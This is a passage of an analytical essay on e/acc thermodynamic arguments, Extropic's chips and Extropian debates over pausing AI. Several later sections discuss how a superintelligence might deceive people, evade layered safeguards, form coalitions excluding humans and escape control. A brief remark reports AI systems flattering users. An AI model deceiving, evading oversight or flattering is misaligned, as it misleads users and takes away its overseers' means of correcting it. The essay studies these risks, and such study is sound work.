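For the first step, Verdon and bayeslord cite the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation". Dissipating energy means turning it into a form that can no longer do work, usually heat. England laid the groundwork for this idea in *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), a paper on why copying produces entropy.

He began with a rule about heat and reversibility. Let *i* and *j* be two exact arrangements of all the particles in a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings. If nothing outside drives the system, then

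*P*(*i* → *j*) / *P*(*j* → *i*) = e^(*Q*/*T*)

Here *P* is the probability of a change within a given time, *Q* is the heat it releases, and *T* is the temperature in units of energy. A change that releases heat equal to 10*T* is therefore about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse.

England extended this rule to conditions that cover a huge number of arrangements, such as "one bacterium" and "two bacteria". During a very short time d*t*, a replicator makes a copy of itself with probability *g* d*t*, and a new copy falls back into its ingredients with probability *δ* d*t*. The ratio of the two is *g*/*δ*, which gives England's bound:

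Δ*q*/*T* + Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*)

- Δ*q* is the average heat released into the surroundings when one copy forms.
- Δ*s* is the change in the system's internal entropy as the ingredients become a copy.
- *g* is the growth rate, or how often each replicator makes a copy.
- *δ* is the decay rate, or how often a copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The left side is the total entropy that one act of copying produces. A population can grow only if *g* is larger than *δ*, which makes the right side positive, so growth always produces entropy.

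England applied the bound to an RNA molecule that the chemists Lincoln and Joyce had evolved in the laboratory. The molecule copies itself by forming a single chemical bond, and its population doubles in about an hour. He estimated *δ* from how long RNA takes to break down in water, and assumed that the internal entropy hardly changes. He then asked what would happen if DNA, which is much more durable, copied itself by the same reaction.

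| | RNA | DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | 4 years | 30 million years |
| Half-life divided by a one-hour doubling time | 35,000 | 260 billion |
| Natural logarithm of that ratio | 10.5 | 26.3 |
| Minimum heat per mole | About 6.5 kcal (England gives 7) | 16 kcal |
| Heat the reaction actually releases per mole | About 10 kcal | About 10 kcal |

The RNA molecule releases more heat than the minimum, so it can double every hour. DNA could not, because the reaction would release too little heat. On the same assumptions, DNA releasing 10 kcal would need at least nearly three years to double. DNA in living cells copies much faster, but it has help from enzymes. England pointed out that an enzyme attached to the DNA should also speed up the reverse reaction, so the figures for bare DNA do not apply.

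England took this as support for the theory that RNA came before DNA in the history of life. It also shows that a replicator can benefit from being fragile, because the bound restricts only the ratio of *g* to *δ*. A replicator that makes 1,000 copies a day and loses one has the same ratio, and so the same minimum entropy per copy, as one that makes a million and loses 1,000, but the second population grows 1,000 times as fast.

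### Whether the universe favours dissipation

England's paper does offer Verdon some support. If two replicators are equally durable and have the same change in internal entropy, the one that releases more heat can grow faster. England concluded that a replicator's maximum fitness depends on how well it exploits the energy around it.

But the bound sets only the minimum heat a process must release, and doesn't imply a tendency to release as much as possible. England calculated that the bacterium *E. coli* releases a little over five times the minimum when it divides. In an earlier preprint, England (2012) had put the figure at under three times. He was impressed by how close the bacterium came to the limit, but noted that the bound would allow it to grow much faster while releasing the same amount of heat. Other factors limit its growth, such as how fast it can build proteins.

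The claim that the universe "exponentially favors" dissipation has a basis in the rule that England started from, but it leaves out half of the equation. Suppose a system can change from its present arrangement into either A or B. Dividing the rule for A by the rule for B gives

*P*(to A) / *P*(to B) = [*P*(back from A) / *P*(back from B)] × e^((*Q*ᴬ − *Q*ᴮ)/*T*)

The last factor grows exponentially with the heat released. If A releases 10*T* more heat than B, this factor favours A by 22,000 to one. But if the return from A is a million times less likely than the return from B, A is about 45 times less likely overall. Firewood in a shed could release a lot of heat, yet it can stay there for decades because nothing starts the reaction. A similar term for the return journey appears when sunlight or another outside source drives the system. More dissipation therefore makes an outcome more likely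 only when other things are equal, which is rarely the case in chemistry and biology.

Dissipation also does not distinguish intelligence from waste. A barrel of oil burning in a ditch produces about as much entropy as one that powers a hospital, and produces it sooner. A physical tendency to use up free energy as fast as possible would therefore not clearly favour the hospital.

There is also a dispute about whether England's bound applies to growth and decay at all. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) applied the bound to a population of *n* replicators, each with a fixed chance of copying itself and a fixed chance of turning back into its ingredients. Each copy would then have to produce at least ln(*g*/*δ*) + ln *n* of entropy. This minimum increases without limit as the population grows, but copying a molecule produces a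 finite amount of entropy, so no real replicator can have both fixed rates.

Real replicators usually decay into waste rather than back into their original ingredients. Kolchinsky points out that this decay is a separate process from replication running backward, so thermodynamics sets no general relation between its rate and the rate of growth. With enough of the right chemical present, RNA's copying reaction has run backward in as little as a minute per unit of RNA, compared with about four years for breakdown in water. England had assumed that breakdown in water was the faster of the two. In *E. coli*, about one cell in 2,000 dies per generation, and putting that death rate into the bound gives a minimum entropy of 7.6. The actual figure is about 330 billion, so the inequality holds but is no use for understanding how bacteria live or die.

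Kolchinsky's criticism does not affect the more general principle that a change which is hard to reverse must produce entropy. In *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), the mathematical physicist David Ruelle derived England's relation by a different method and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. But even the uncontested physics sets only a minimum on the entropy a change must produce, which is a problem for e/acc.

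### Replication, companies and Fisher's theorem

The second step is partly true for reasons that have little to do with entropy. Things that copy themselves well become common, whether or not they use much energy. England described simpler construction and quicker decay as ways for a replicator to succeed on little energy. Evolution can therefore produce both large brains and stripped-down parasites.

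The fourth step is also partly true but overstated. Markets do direct resources to many companies that people find useful. But a company can also gain resources by polluting a river or buying up its rivals, which leaves civilisation worse off. Useful and harmful companies can't be told apart by thermodynamics, since both turn free energy into entropy.

For the fifth step, Verdon and bayeslord rely on a theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In biology, fitness means success in leaving descendants. According to the theorem, natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the heritable variance in fitness, a measure of how much its members differ in inherited fitness.

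Suppose half of a population grows by 1% a year and the other half by 3%. The average growth rate is 2%, each half differs from it by one percentage point, and the variance is 0.01² = 0.0001. Selection therefore raises the average by 0.01 percentage points a year at first, as the faster half becomes a larger share of the population. If the two halves grew by 0% and 4%, the average would still start at 2%, but it would initially rise four times as fast.

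This is a good argument for letting many companies try many things. But the theorem covers only the change that selection causes, and average fitness can still fall if the environment gets worse. Fitness is also different from welfare, since viruses can gain fitness at the expense of the people they infect. And regulation may sometimes increase variety, as when a law breaks up a monopoly.

The largest problem is that selection needs survivors. If 100 companies try risky designs and half go bankrupt, the other half carry on with the better designs. But if one bad design can kill everybody, adding variety makes it more likely that somebody will try it. Anders Sandberg used a related idea against the Sysop in 2001, hoping that some people would be distant or different enough to survive a mistake. Fisher's theorem cannot show that superintelligence would leave any such survivors.

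Verdon and bayeslord argue more convincingly that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system, receive information that gets worse as it passes up the hierarchy, and may become corrupt. Max More's Open Society principle contains much the same objection to planning by experts. The objection is strong against a government that tries to manage the whole economy, but weaker against a ban on one dangerous project. A factory owner can forbid smoking near the fireworks without a model of the rest of the factory. If nobody can predict what a complex system will do, Verdon and bayeslord also cannot predict that accelerating it will turn out well.

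### From what happens to what people should do

Even if every step so far were correct and the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that people should help. The philosopher David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers often move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. In a comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a reader imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that her death is the will of the universe and her body will return nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that does not justify letting her die.

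Calling the tendency irresistible would not justify accelerating it either, because people have no need to accelerate something that will prevail whatever they do. If they can change the outcome, they can also resist the tendency, and they need some other reason to choose between accelerating and resisting it.

Verdon and bayeslord could answer by dropping their appeal to the will of the universe and starting from the value in swarthy's post, that consciousness should survive and spread. They would then use physics only to work out how to achieve this. A single disaster could end life on one planet, and most free energy lies elsewhere, so life must eventually spread beyond Earth to last. That takes energy, technology and intelligence. People who stop developing these may lose influence to people who continue, and another disaster may strike while they wait. This argument doesn't require carelessness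 about AI. The New Atlantis reports that both founders have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, and bayeslord called such "reliability engineering" valuable.

This version is much stronger because it combines a value that many people share with claims about the world that evidence could support or undermine, and it needs no theorem about replicators. But it doesn't clearly favour speed. Nick Bostrom also wanted an enormous future, and he calculated in 2003 that delaying it would sacrifice very little of its value compared with extinction. Someone who accepts the value and still wants speed has to show that waiting makes consciousness less likely to survive.

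Verdon and bayeslord also have to show that the machines will be conscious. They say there is "no need to worry" about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, which they think would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage, but they do not explain what the disadvantage is. If consciousness uses energy and adds nothing to performance, selection should remove it.

Whether the machines would be conscious could decide the whole question. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cautious course gives conscious beings a 60% chance of surviving for the long term. A fast course gives some intelligent civilisation an 80% chance of surviving, but machines replace people in it, and there is only a 50% chance that those machines are conscious. Consciousness then has a 40% chance of surviving on the fast course. Someone who wants to preserve the light of consciousness could therefore lose it by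 backing the civilisation most likely to last.

### Extropy, entropy and the price of order

Max More was careful not to give extropy a will. In the 2003 Principles, he explained that he wrote phrases such as "extropy seeks" only for brevity. He meant extropy as a metaphor for whatever helps people flourish, not as a real thing or force in nature. Verdon and bayeslord put "will of the universe" in quotation marks, so they may not think the universe literally wants anything either. But unlike More's, their argument depends on a real physical tendency described by thermodynamics.

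Extropy is also different from low entropy. A perfect crystal near absolute zero has almost no entropy, yet it has no intelligence or vitality and cannot improve itself. Extropy is More's name for the qualities he valued, and no instrument could measure it.

Extropians oppose entropy in the everyday sense of ageing, decay and death, while Verdon and bayeslord welcome its production as a sign of life at work. The two positions are compatible with the same physics, because reducing entropy in one place always increases it by at least as much elsewhere. If a freezer at 270 kelvins, just below the freezing point of water, removes 100 joules of heat from the food inside, the food's entropy falls by 100/270, or about 0.37 joules per kelvin. If the motor uses 50 joules, the freezer releases 150 joules into a kitchen at 300 kelvins, raising the kitchen's entropy by 150/300, or 0.50 joules per kelvin.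 Total entropy therefore rises by about 0.13 joules per kelvin. A therapy that kept people young would work in the same way, so an Extropian who lived for a thousand years would produce far more entropy than one who died at 80.

The two sides differ in what they count as the benefit. For an Extropian, the benefit is the preserved food or the healthy person, and the waste heat is an unwanted byproduct. Suppose an engineer built a freezer that needed only 20 joules for the same job, so that it added 0.40 joules per kelvin of entropy to the kitchen instead of 0.50. An Extropian would prefer the new freezer, while someone who valued entropy production itself would prefer the old one.

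Verdon would surely prefer the new one too. He and bayeslord write about turning free energy into "utility" and building smarter civilisations, aims that are much closer to extropy than to entropy. They differ from More in caring less about who benefits. More defined his metaphor of extropy in terms of human flourishing and expected people to extend their own lives and abilities. Verdon and bayeslord care about the growth of civilisation and have "no particular allegiance" to biological life.

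More rejected faith in any outside force, whether God, the state or extraterrestrials, because he thought it made people passive. Verdon and bayeslord, by contrast, describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

### Extropic and its chips

Verdon's company, Extropic, shares its name with an adjective More uses in the 2003 Principles for actions, qualities or outcomes that embody or further extropy. This suggests that Verdon knew the word's history but doesn't prove it. He could have encountered the idea through Land, who also wrote about extropy, and a physicist looking for the opposite of "entropic" could arrive at the name unaided.

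According to T0@st's *Extropic Intends to Accelerate AI through Thermodynamic Computing*, Verdon founded Extropic in 2022, the year e/acc began. The company wants to make AI use much less energy. Many AI programs work by sampling, which means choosing at random among possible outputs, some more likely than others. Ordinary chips suppress the random electrical noise in their circuits, then use energy to calculate numbers that look random. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) introduces the thermodynamic sampling unit, which uses the noise directly. Academic researchers had proposed similar devices for decades, and Extropic set out to build one that ordinary chip factories could mass-produce.

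The basic component is the "pbit", a circuit that flickers between 0 and 1 and spends a programmable share of its time in each state. A pbit's neighbours can push it toward 0 or 1. If their combined push is *x*, the pbit takes the value 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which is 50% when *x* is 0 and about 88% when *x* is 2. The chip updates its pbits in groups, so that no two connected pbits change at once. After many rounds, the pattern of ones and zeros across the chip is a sample from the distribution the programmer specified.

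Extropic announced its first chip, X0, in the autumn of 2025, along with a desktop machine called XTR-0, and has sent dozens of the machines to early users. In the summer of 2026 it announced a much larger chip, Z1. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) describes Z1 as having 269,568 pbits, each connected to 16 neighbours, producing samples more than 50 million times a second, and using less than one watt. The company has finished the design and sent it for manufacture, and plans to give customers early access in 2027. It also plans to build a cluster of a billion pbits, which would need about 3,700 of these chips.

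Extropic estimates that its Z1 chip uses up to 10,000 times less energy than graphics processors on suitable programs. Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models and most commercial AI today, are less suited to the chip. In September 2026, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) introduced a family of transformer-like models that divide their work between Z1 and conventional processors, with an energy saving of more than 100 times. The work left on conventional processors limits the possible saving. If that work accounted for 10% of the original energy use, the total could fall by at most a factor of ten, however efficient Z1 was.

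On 29 July 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, part of which would help it make a new version of the chip, Z1.5, at an American factory. The funding depends on a final agreement and on Extropic's progress. Government funding might surprise readers of Verdon's 2022 notes, since he and bayeslord had written that the free market should find the uses of a new technology. A grant is much milder than the control they opposed, and Extropic points out that the federal government was an early customer for the first integrated circuits. Still, officials as well as investors are deciding which kind of computer deserves more money.

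## Extropian veterans on AI doom and calls for a pause, 2023 to 2026

Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky both declined to sign the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause, for opposite reasons. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME on 29 March that six months would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little.

Yudkowsky thought the letter's signatories were worried about AI that could compete with people when they should have been worried about AI smarter than people. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical points lie, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing. He also thought a pause would help only if someone learned how to make the next machine safe before the pause ended. According to the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon in *AI Apocalypse* (2023), Yudkowsky thought this could take decades. He therefore called for a complete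 shutdown, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary.

In *The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, Yudkowsky says that a machine smarter than people would not have to hate them to kill them, because the future it most preferred would use all the atoms for something other than keeping people alive. Dan Clemmensen had warned the Extropians list in 1996 that an AI might destroy humanity as a side effect.

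### More's case against a moratorium

Max More called the moratorium "a terrible idea" in "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress", a spring 2023 essay that Cannon summarises. He thought bombing data centres and jailing researchers would be even worse. He argued that people had wrongly predicted global disasters for centuries. Because apocalypse sells books and films, he wanted strong evidence before taking another prediction seriously.

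In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) made the same argument with examples. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. Five years later the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that famine would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s.

Ehrlich's mistake supports Max More's argument better than Russell's mistake does. If the famine had come, survivors would have recorded it, so a run of failed famine forecasts suggests that forecasters exaggerate. But nobody could look back on a correct forecast of human extinction, so every such forecast in the history books is wrong, whether the danger was large or small.

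More also doubted that a pause would work. He expected China and Russia to ignore it and perhaps gain an advantage. He also warned of a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving while training stops, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. If the computing power available for the largest model doubles every six months, a six-month pause would end in a single doubling, which is hardly alarming, but a ten-year pause would end in an increase of about a million times. The larger figure depends on companies continuing to buy chips they may not use. A long halt would probably reduce demand for chips, and a treaty could limit chips as well as training.

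More favored some limits on AI developers. He opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems, preferred special-purpose AI to general AI, and asked for reasonable transparency. He also wanted companies to keep some of their research confidential so that bad actors could not catch up too quickly. This confidentiality conflicts with transparency, since outsiders can only check what a company is willing to show them.

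### Eight conditions or four routes

In June 2023, More published "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", in which he urged people to consider how much better AI could make their lives. To estimate the danger, he borrowed a list of eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan. According to Krishnan's list, doom requires an AI that has real intelligence, pursues its own goals, can act in the world, cannot be controlled, is unique, has an alien morality, improves itself and deceives people. The futurist David Wood quotes the list in *The rise of AI* (2023), his reply to More.

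If every condition is necessary, the chance of doom is the product of their probabilities. Eight conditions at 50% each give 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, while eight at 90% each give 43%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so one person who guesses 50% for each condition and another who guesses 90% will reach estimates of doom that differ more than a hundredfold.

Multiplying this way also assumes that the conditions are independent, meaning that whether one holds does not change the odds of the others. This is unlikely, because an AI intelligent enough to improve itself would probably also be good at deceiving people and escaping their control. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI achieves real intelligence. If it does, each of the other seven conditions independently has a 90% chance of holding, and if it does not, each has a 10% chance. Every condition still has a 50% chance overall,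 but the chance that all eight hold is 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or about 24%, which is roughly sixty times the original answer.

Some of the conditions may not be necessary either. An AI that nobody can stop has little reason to deceive anyone, and several AIs could crowd people out as thoroughly as one.

Wood objected that More was considering only one way for things to go wrong. Someone might misconfigure or hack an AI. The AI might have a design flaw, meet a situation its makers never expected, or interact badly with other AIs. Wood grouped the failures into four families and argued that their probabilities add up. If any one of four independent routes is enough for a catastrophe, and each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%.

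This figure is lower if the routes depend on each other. If the same reckless race between companies caused all four failures or none, the chance of catastrophe would be only 5%. Wood also wrote that a catastrophe would come from adverse developments in two or more of his factors, which complicates his case. If a catastrophe requires failures on at least two of the four routes, and the routes are independent, the chance falls to 1.4%.

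| Assumptions | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Eight independent conditions at 50% each, all necessary | 0.4% |
| The same, with seven conditions depending strongly on the first | 24% |
| Eight independent conditions at 90% each, all necessary | 43% |
| Four independent routes at 5% each, any one sufficient | 18.5% |
| The same four routes, always occurring together | 5% |
| Four independent routes at 5% each, at least two needed | 1.4% |

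In a comment on 26 June 2023, More admitted that multiplying the probabilities had made him uneasy and that he had ended up presenting his own list of obstacles to disaster without multiplying them. He still thought this approach mostly suited the specific scenario the "doomers" described, but he agreed that Wood's addition made "a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks.

More's concession matters because, if Yudkowsky's scenario is only one of several routes to catastrophe, showing that it is improbable does not show that the total risk is low. Even 0.4% may be too high, since a 0.4% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 32 million expected deaths. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for the principle that the greater the possible damage, the less likely a risk has to be before people take it seriously.

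### Liability instead of a department of AI

Wood thought More had also unfairly described regulation as a rule that blocks every innovation until someone proves it safe. Wood wanted regulators to distinguish local harm, which people can learn from, from ruin, which may be global and final.

More answered that he had proposed measures that would slow AI down. He wanted existing law to hold the makers and users of AI responsible, through liability, product recalls, contracts and insurance. He opposed a central department of AI, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example of what such agencies become. He also recommended the economist Gordon Tullock's work on the incentives of officials. Nuclear regulators, for instance, can expect to be blamed for an accident but seldom for a power station that nobody built, so they have a reason to refuse permission.

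Liability gives a company the opposite incentive, because it can profit from a product but must pay for any damage it causes. This works well as long as the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most what it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap for moderately large disasters. Neither liability nor insurance could cover human extinction, since no courts, insurers or victims would remain.

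Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called liability a useful tool that did not resolve his larger worries in testimony to the Canadian Parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca. He argued that rules written for one industry will not fit a general-purpose model, because a model that helps a biologist discover drugs may also help someone hack computers or make a dangerous compound. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he discussed whether limits on training, chip tracking, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China could buy time.

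More's criticism of regulators applies to such an agreement, but less strongly than to a department that approves every AI product. An inspector who only checks whether a data centre exceeds a fixed limit has less discretion for companies to influence. The limit would still need revising as technology changed, and companies would lobby over the revisions.

### Hanson on waiting, Miller on singletons

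In 2023, Robin Hanson opposed any regulation of AI. In an article in the magazine *Reason*, which Bailey quotes, he accepted that future AIs might fail in new ways and that people might then want new forms of control, but he saw no point in designing those controls before anyone knew much about the failures. He wrote that today would be the last day to prevent Armageddon only in "crazy scenarios".

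This is good advice if the first serious failures are small enough to survive and obvious enough to learn from. Hanson has reason to expect such failures, because he has argued since 1996 that no AI will get far ahead of its rivals, and he debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008. In his thought experiment *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson described companies whose tools improve one another, so that they all advance unusually quickly. He thought these "storms" of mutual improvement usually died down soon, and he counted no more than three great ones in human history.

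Such storms are rare, which is evidence against expecting one in any particular decade. But AI companies now deliberately use AI to improve AI, the kind of cycle Hanson described. Waiting is also riskier than it was in 2023. If an AI can replace a leading company's programmers by about 2028, as the AI Futures Project expects, legislators may have little time to design controls after the first clear warning.

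Mark Miller opposes a pause because he fears it would concentrate power. Foresight Institute's *Paperclips and Pyramids* describes him as chief scientist of the software company Agoric and a pioneer of smart contracts, programs that carry out agreements automatically. In 2025 he debated Yudkowsky for four hours, with Christine Peterson as moderator. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty banning superintelligence, while Miller argued that a pause would make a singleton, a single ruling power, more likely. Miller considers a singleton the greatest danger.

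This could happen in at least two ways. An authority strong enough to stop everyone else from building superintelligence might later build it itself. Or a secret project might continue while law-abiding competitors paused, and finish well ahead of any rival. The chance of a secret project depends heavily on how well inspectors can detect large collections of chips. An agreement between rival states that monitor each other would concentrate less power than a world government would.

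Miller wants to spread power among many people and AIs and to preserve human institutions as AI develops. This keeps people safe only if the AIs continue to include them. He and Yudkowsky spent about half an hour discussing coalitions, including whether superintelligences might form one without humans. A coalition strong enough to take everything gains nothing by adding a weak member. But AIs that abolished human property rights would set a precedent, and any of them might be the next to lose its property. Each AI therefore has a reason to respect the rules, as long as it cannot be sure of staying among the strongest.

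They also discussed computer security, which Miller's plan needs so that AIs can work together without seizing one another's resources. Their examples included seL4, an operating system core with a mathematical proof of its security, and Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses one part of a memory chip until bits in a neighbouring part change. A proof about software assumes that the memory works as designed, so it does not cover this attack. Engineers can extend such proofs to the hardware, but a superintelligence might find a physical effect that the proofs omit.

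### The debate of 9 January 2026

In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) invited members of another mailing list to hear "four longtime friends with different views" discuss whether the choice was really between prohibition and unquestioned acceleration. The friends were Vita-More, More, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg. Two of them, who had known Yudkowsky since he was about 15, recall on The Last Invention that he read the Extropians list in the middle of the night to hide it from his parents, and that he visited them in California in Orthodox Jewish dress.

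Mindplex published an account by an openly pro-AI writer. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the 70-minute recording, includes more of the exchanges, though its exact wording deserves some caution.

Yudkowsky's central complaint was that language models are "black boxes", whose developers can see what they do but cannot inspect their workings well enough to know why. Max More asked whether the danger came from transformers and current training methods or from any superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that any black-box method would lead to much the same problems, and that a safer machine would need a "white box" design that people could understand, as he had once hoped to build with Friendly AI. By 2026 he doubted that even this would be enough, because he had seen how carelessly people handled black boxes.

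The Mindplex writer replied that people are black boxes to one another too. That is true, but people have similar brains, and a dangerous person is usually no stronger than the people who have to stop him. Yudkowsky compared research into how AI models work to reading the mind of an alien opponent who is smarter than you and getting smarter. You may learn a good deal about the opponent this way and still lose.

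More did not see why many AIs, trained differently and under different pressures, would all turn against people. He suggested that some might be content with a good enough result instead of pursuing one goal to the limit. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, would treat people much as an AI with one goal would. A farmer, a builder and a miner have different plans for a meadow, but any of them would destroy the home of the mice there. More's suggestion about contentment is harder to dismiss, but contentment would protect people only if all the powerful AIs were easily satisfied, or if the satisfied ones could restrain the rest.

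Sandberg drew a hopeful comparison with evolution. Natural selection favored only successful reproduction, yet humans escaped its control and came to care about much else. An AI might similarly turn into something richer than its makers intended. Yudkowsky found nature "wonderful but also pretty horrifying" and did not want to bet on a blind process. The comparison also implies that AI would escape human control.

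### Layers of protection and a treaty with bombs

Sandberg took the danger more seriously than More did but did not think that safety had to be perfect. He favoured the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard has holes but several layers together stop most failures. If each of five independent safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten, only one in 100,000 gets past them all. Sandberg admitted that the layers would eventually fail. After 100,000 dangerous actions, the chance that at least one has got past all five is about 63%.

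The layers are also unlikely to be independent. If 1% of dangerous actions come from an AI that understands all five safeguards and can evade them together, at least one dangerous action in 100 gets through. The eight conditions for doom have the same problem, and in both cases the danger is much greater than simple multiplication would give. Layers are therefore most useful against accidents and people of ordinary ability, and least reliable against an AI that searches for gaps in them.

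Sandberg also worried about what ordinary people could do with AI. He said he had come close to making a bioweapon with a language model's help. A biosecurity researcher he showed this to was dismissive at first, but turned pale when Sandberg mentioned another paper he had been reading. Yudkowsky cited "Moore's Law of Mad Science", a half-joking rule that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Others at the event proposed a "technological immune system" of defences such as vaccines, much as Drexler and Kurzweil had done for nanotechnology.

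According to Stellar Moments, Sandberg distinguished between threats that need control from above, such as nuclear weapons, and threats that many independent defenders can handle, such as computer viruses. He thought AI might lie somewhere in between.

Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about people who ignored an agreement not to build superintelligence. He described a treaty between the United States and China. If North Korea broke it, the two powers would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons, because they would fear AI more than nuclear war. Mindplex reports that he would call this a success if humanity survived, even if a conventional war resulted.

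Max More objected that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI development, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to freedom. Sandberg thought treaties had more power than people assumed, but pointed out that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which require huge enrichment plants. AI is also becoming more efficient. If training a dangerous model cost $1 billion today and the cost fell by two-thirds each year, it would cost about $17,000 after ten years. A treaty that began by inspecting a few giant data centres would eventually have to cover small businesses and private homes, unless it also stopped the research that makes training cheaper. More's fear is therefore more plausible for a ban lasting decades than for one lasting a few years.

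Yudkowsky expressed "some hope" for using the time a ban would provide to make people more intelligent, since many people start out friendly and others can check whether they stay that way. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded humans who would modify one member of the group, study the result and proceed carefully. Sandberg has long favoured this route too. In 2000, Yudkowsky had chosen AI because he thought human enhancement and uploading would take too long, an objection that a long enough ban would remove.

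### Two-sided alignment

Vita-More wanted alignment to work in both directions. She argued that a machine able to express preferences may deserve moral consideration even if nobody can prove it is conscious, and that people should make some concessions to those preferences. She compared this to business, where someone who takes "every dime on the table" soon has nobody who wants to trade with him.

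This is sensible between parties that need each other, and it may discourage a moderately capable AI from trying to escape. It offers less protection against a machine that can do everything without human help. People would have to treat that machine kindly first and hope it reciprocated, since nothing would compel it to. Vita-More's approach also requires people to know what a machine actually prefers. At the same event, More noted that AI systems had started flattering users by telling them how brilliant their questions were. A system trained to please may express the preferences its users would like to hear.

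"We're all good people," Vita-More told the other three. "We're not aligned." The Mindplex writer took this as evidence that some misalignment is normal and even helps progress. But none of the four friends could have overpowered the rest of humanity, so their disagreements were safe in a way that disagreement with a superintelligence might not be.

### Ageing, mathematics and "nothing truly novel"

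More's strongest emotional argument in the debate was that everyone alive is already dying. If AGI could prevent death from ageing, blocking it would also lead to deaths, and how many would depend on what the ban covered. More himself prefers special-purpose AI, and a ban on superintelligence could still let scientists use such systems to search for drugs. The ban would then lead only to the deaths that only superintelligence could have prevented.

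Prisco's *A conversation with Max More* reports that More also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future, and that he expects regulation and culture to slow the adoption of new technology. These doubts make the catastrophe Yudkowsky predicts seem less imminent, but they also imply that a short pause would cause fewer deaths by delaying a cure for ageing. More can still argue that a pause might last for decades.

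He went further in the January debate, where Stellar Moments paraphrases him as saying that language models were reaching the limits of scaling, were running out of good training data, and had not done anything truly novel. Mathematical results from later that year contradict the last claim but do not settle the other two. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse", djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. djbinder also found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a long search can sometimes turn up without much insight. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

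AI's mathematical results do not show that it will soon cure ageing, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while doctors may have to wait years to learn whether a treatment keeps people young. More's point about slow institutions and experiments still holds. But he can no longer support his doubts about superintelligence by saying that these systems produce nothing new. As those doubts weaken, both his hopes for AI and Yudkowsky's fears become more urgent.

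### A difference of values or of predictions

Yudkowsky told the others in the debate, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." The views of Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with him, offer some support for this. Soares told The Last Invention that he is still a techno-optimist. He supports nuclear energy and wants supersonic passenger jets. He makes an exception for superintelligence because of his forecast about that technology, not because he dislikes change in general.

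More and Yudkowsky may still weigh freedom differently. Suppose a ban would certainly prevent extinction by AI but would carry a 10% risk of permanent world tyranny. Someone who thinks the tyranny would be half as bad as extinction should support the ban if the risk of extinction from AI is above 5%, while someone who thinks it would be just as bad should support the ban only if that risk is above 10%. This large difference in values only doubles the threshold, whereas estimates of the risk range from well under 1% to near certainty. Yudkowsky's forecast is high enough to justify the ban under either set of values, and a forecast below 5% would rule it out under both. The difference in values changes the answer only for someone who puts the risk between 5% and 10%.

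The invented figures leave out people who would not see humanity's replacement as a disaster. All four speakers wanted humanity to survive. The Mindplex writer also hopes for peaceful coexistence, but believes the future belongs to AGI and superintelligence and calls them "our mind children", after Moravec. Hanson wrote in 2010 that he could accept descendants whose values people today would dislike. Someone who sees the machines as humanity's children could agree with all of Yudkowsky's predictions about who will inherit the Earth and still see much less reason to stop the machines.

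## Optimism as a chosen attitude and as an estimate of the odds

More and Yudkowsky also disagree about how people should think about the future. More made optimism one of the Extropian Principles because he thought positive expectations lead people to act. Yudkowsky taught that confidence should match the evidence, whatever that does to morale. Their advice conflicts less often than it seems to, because "optimism" can mean an attitude toward a task or an estimate of its chances of success.

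### More's dynamic optimism

More set out the attitude in an essay that *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More* (2010) lists as "Dynamic Optimism: An Extropian Cognitive-Emotional Virtue" and dates to 1992. More (1997), in *PHIL/PSYCH*, remembered it as a 1990 essay in the sixth issue of *Extropy*. Reboil's index puts it in the eighth issue. That issue also reviewed a 1991 book by Eric Drexler and two co-authors, so More's date of 1990 is probably too early.

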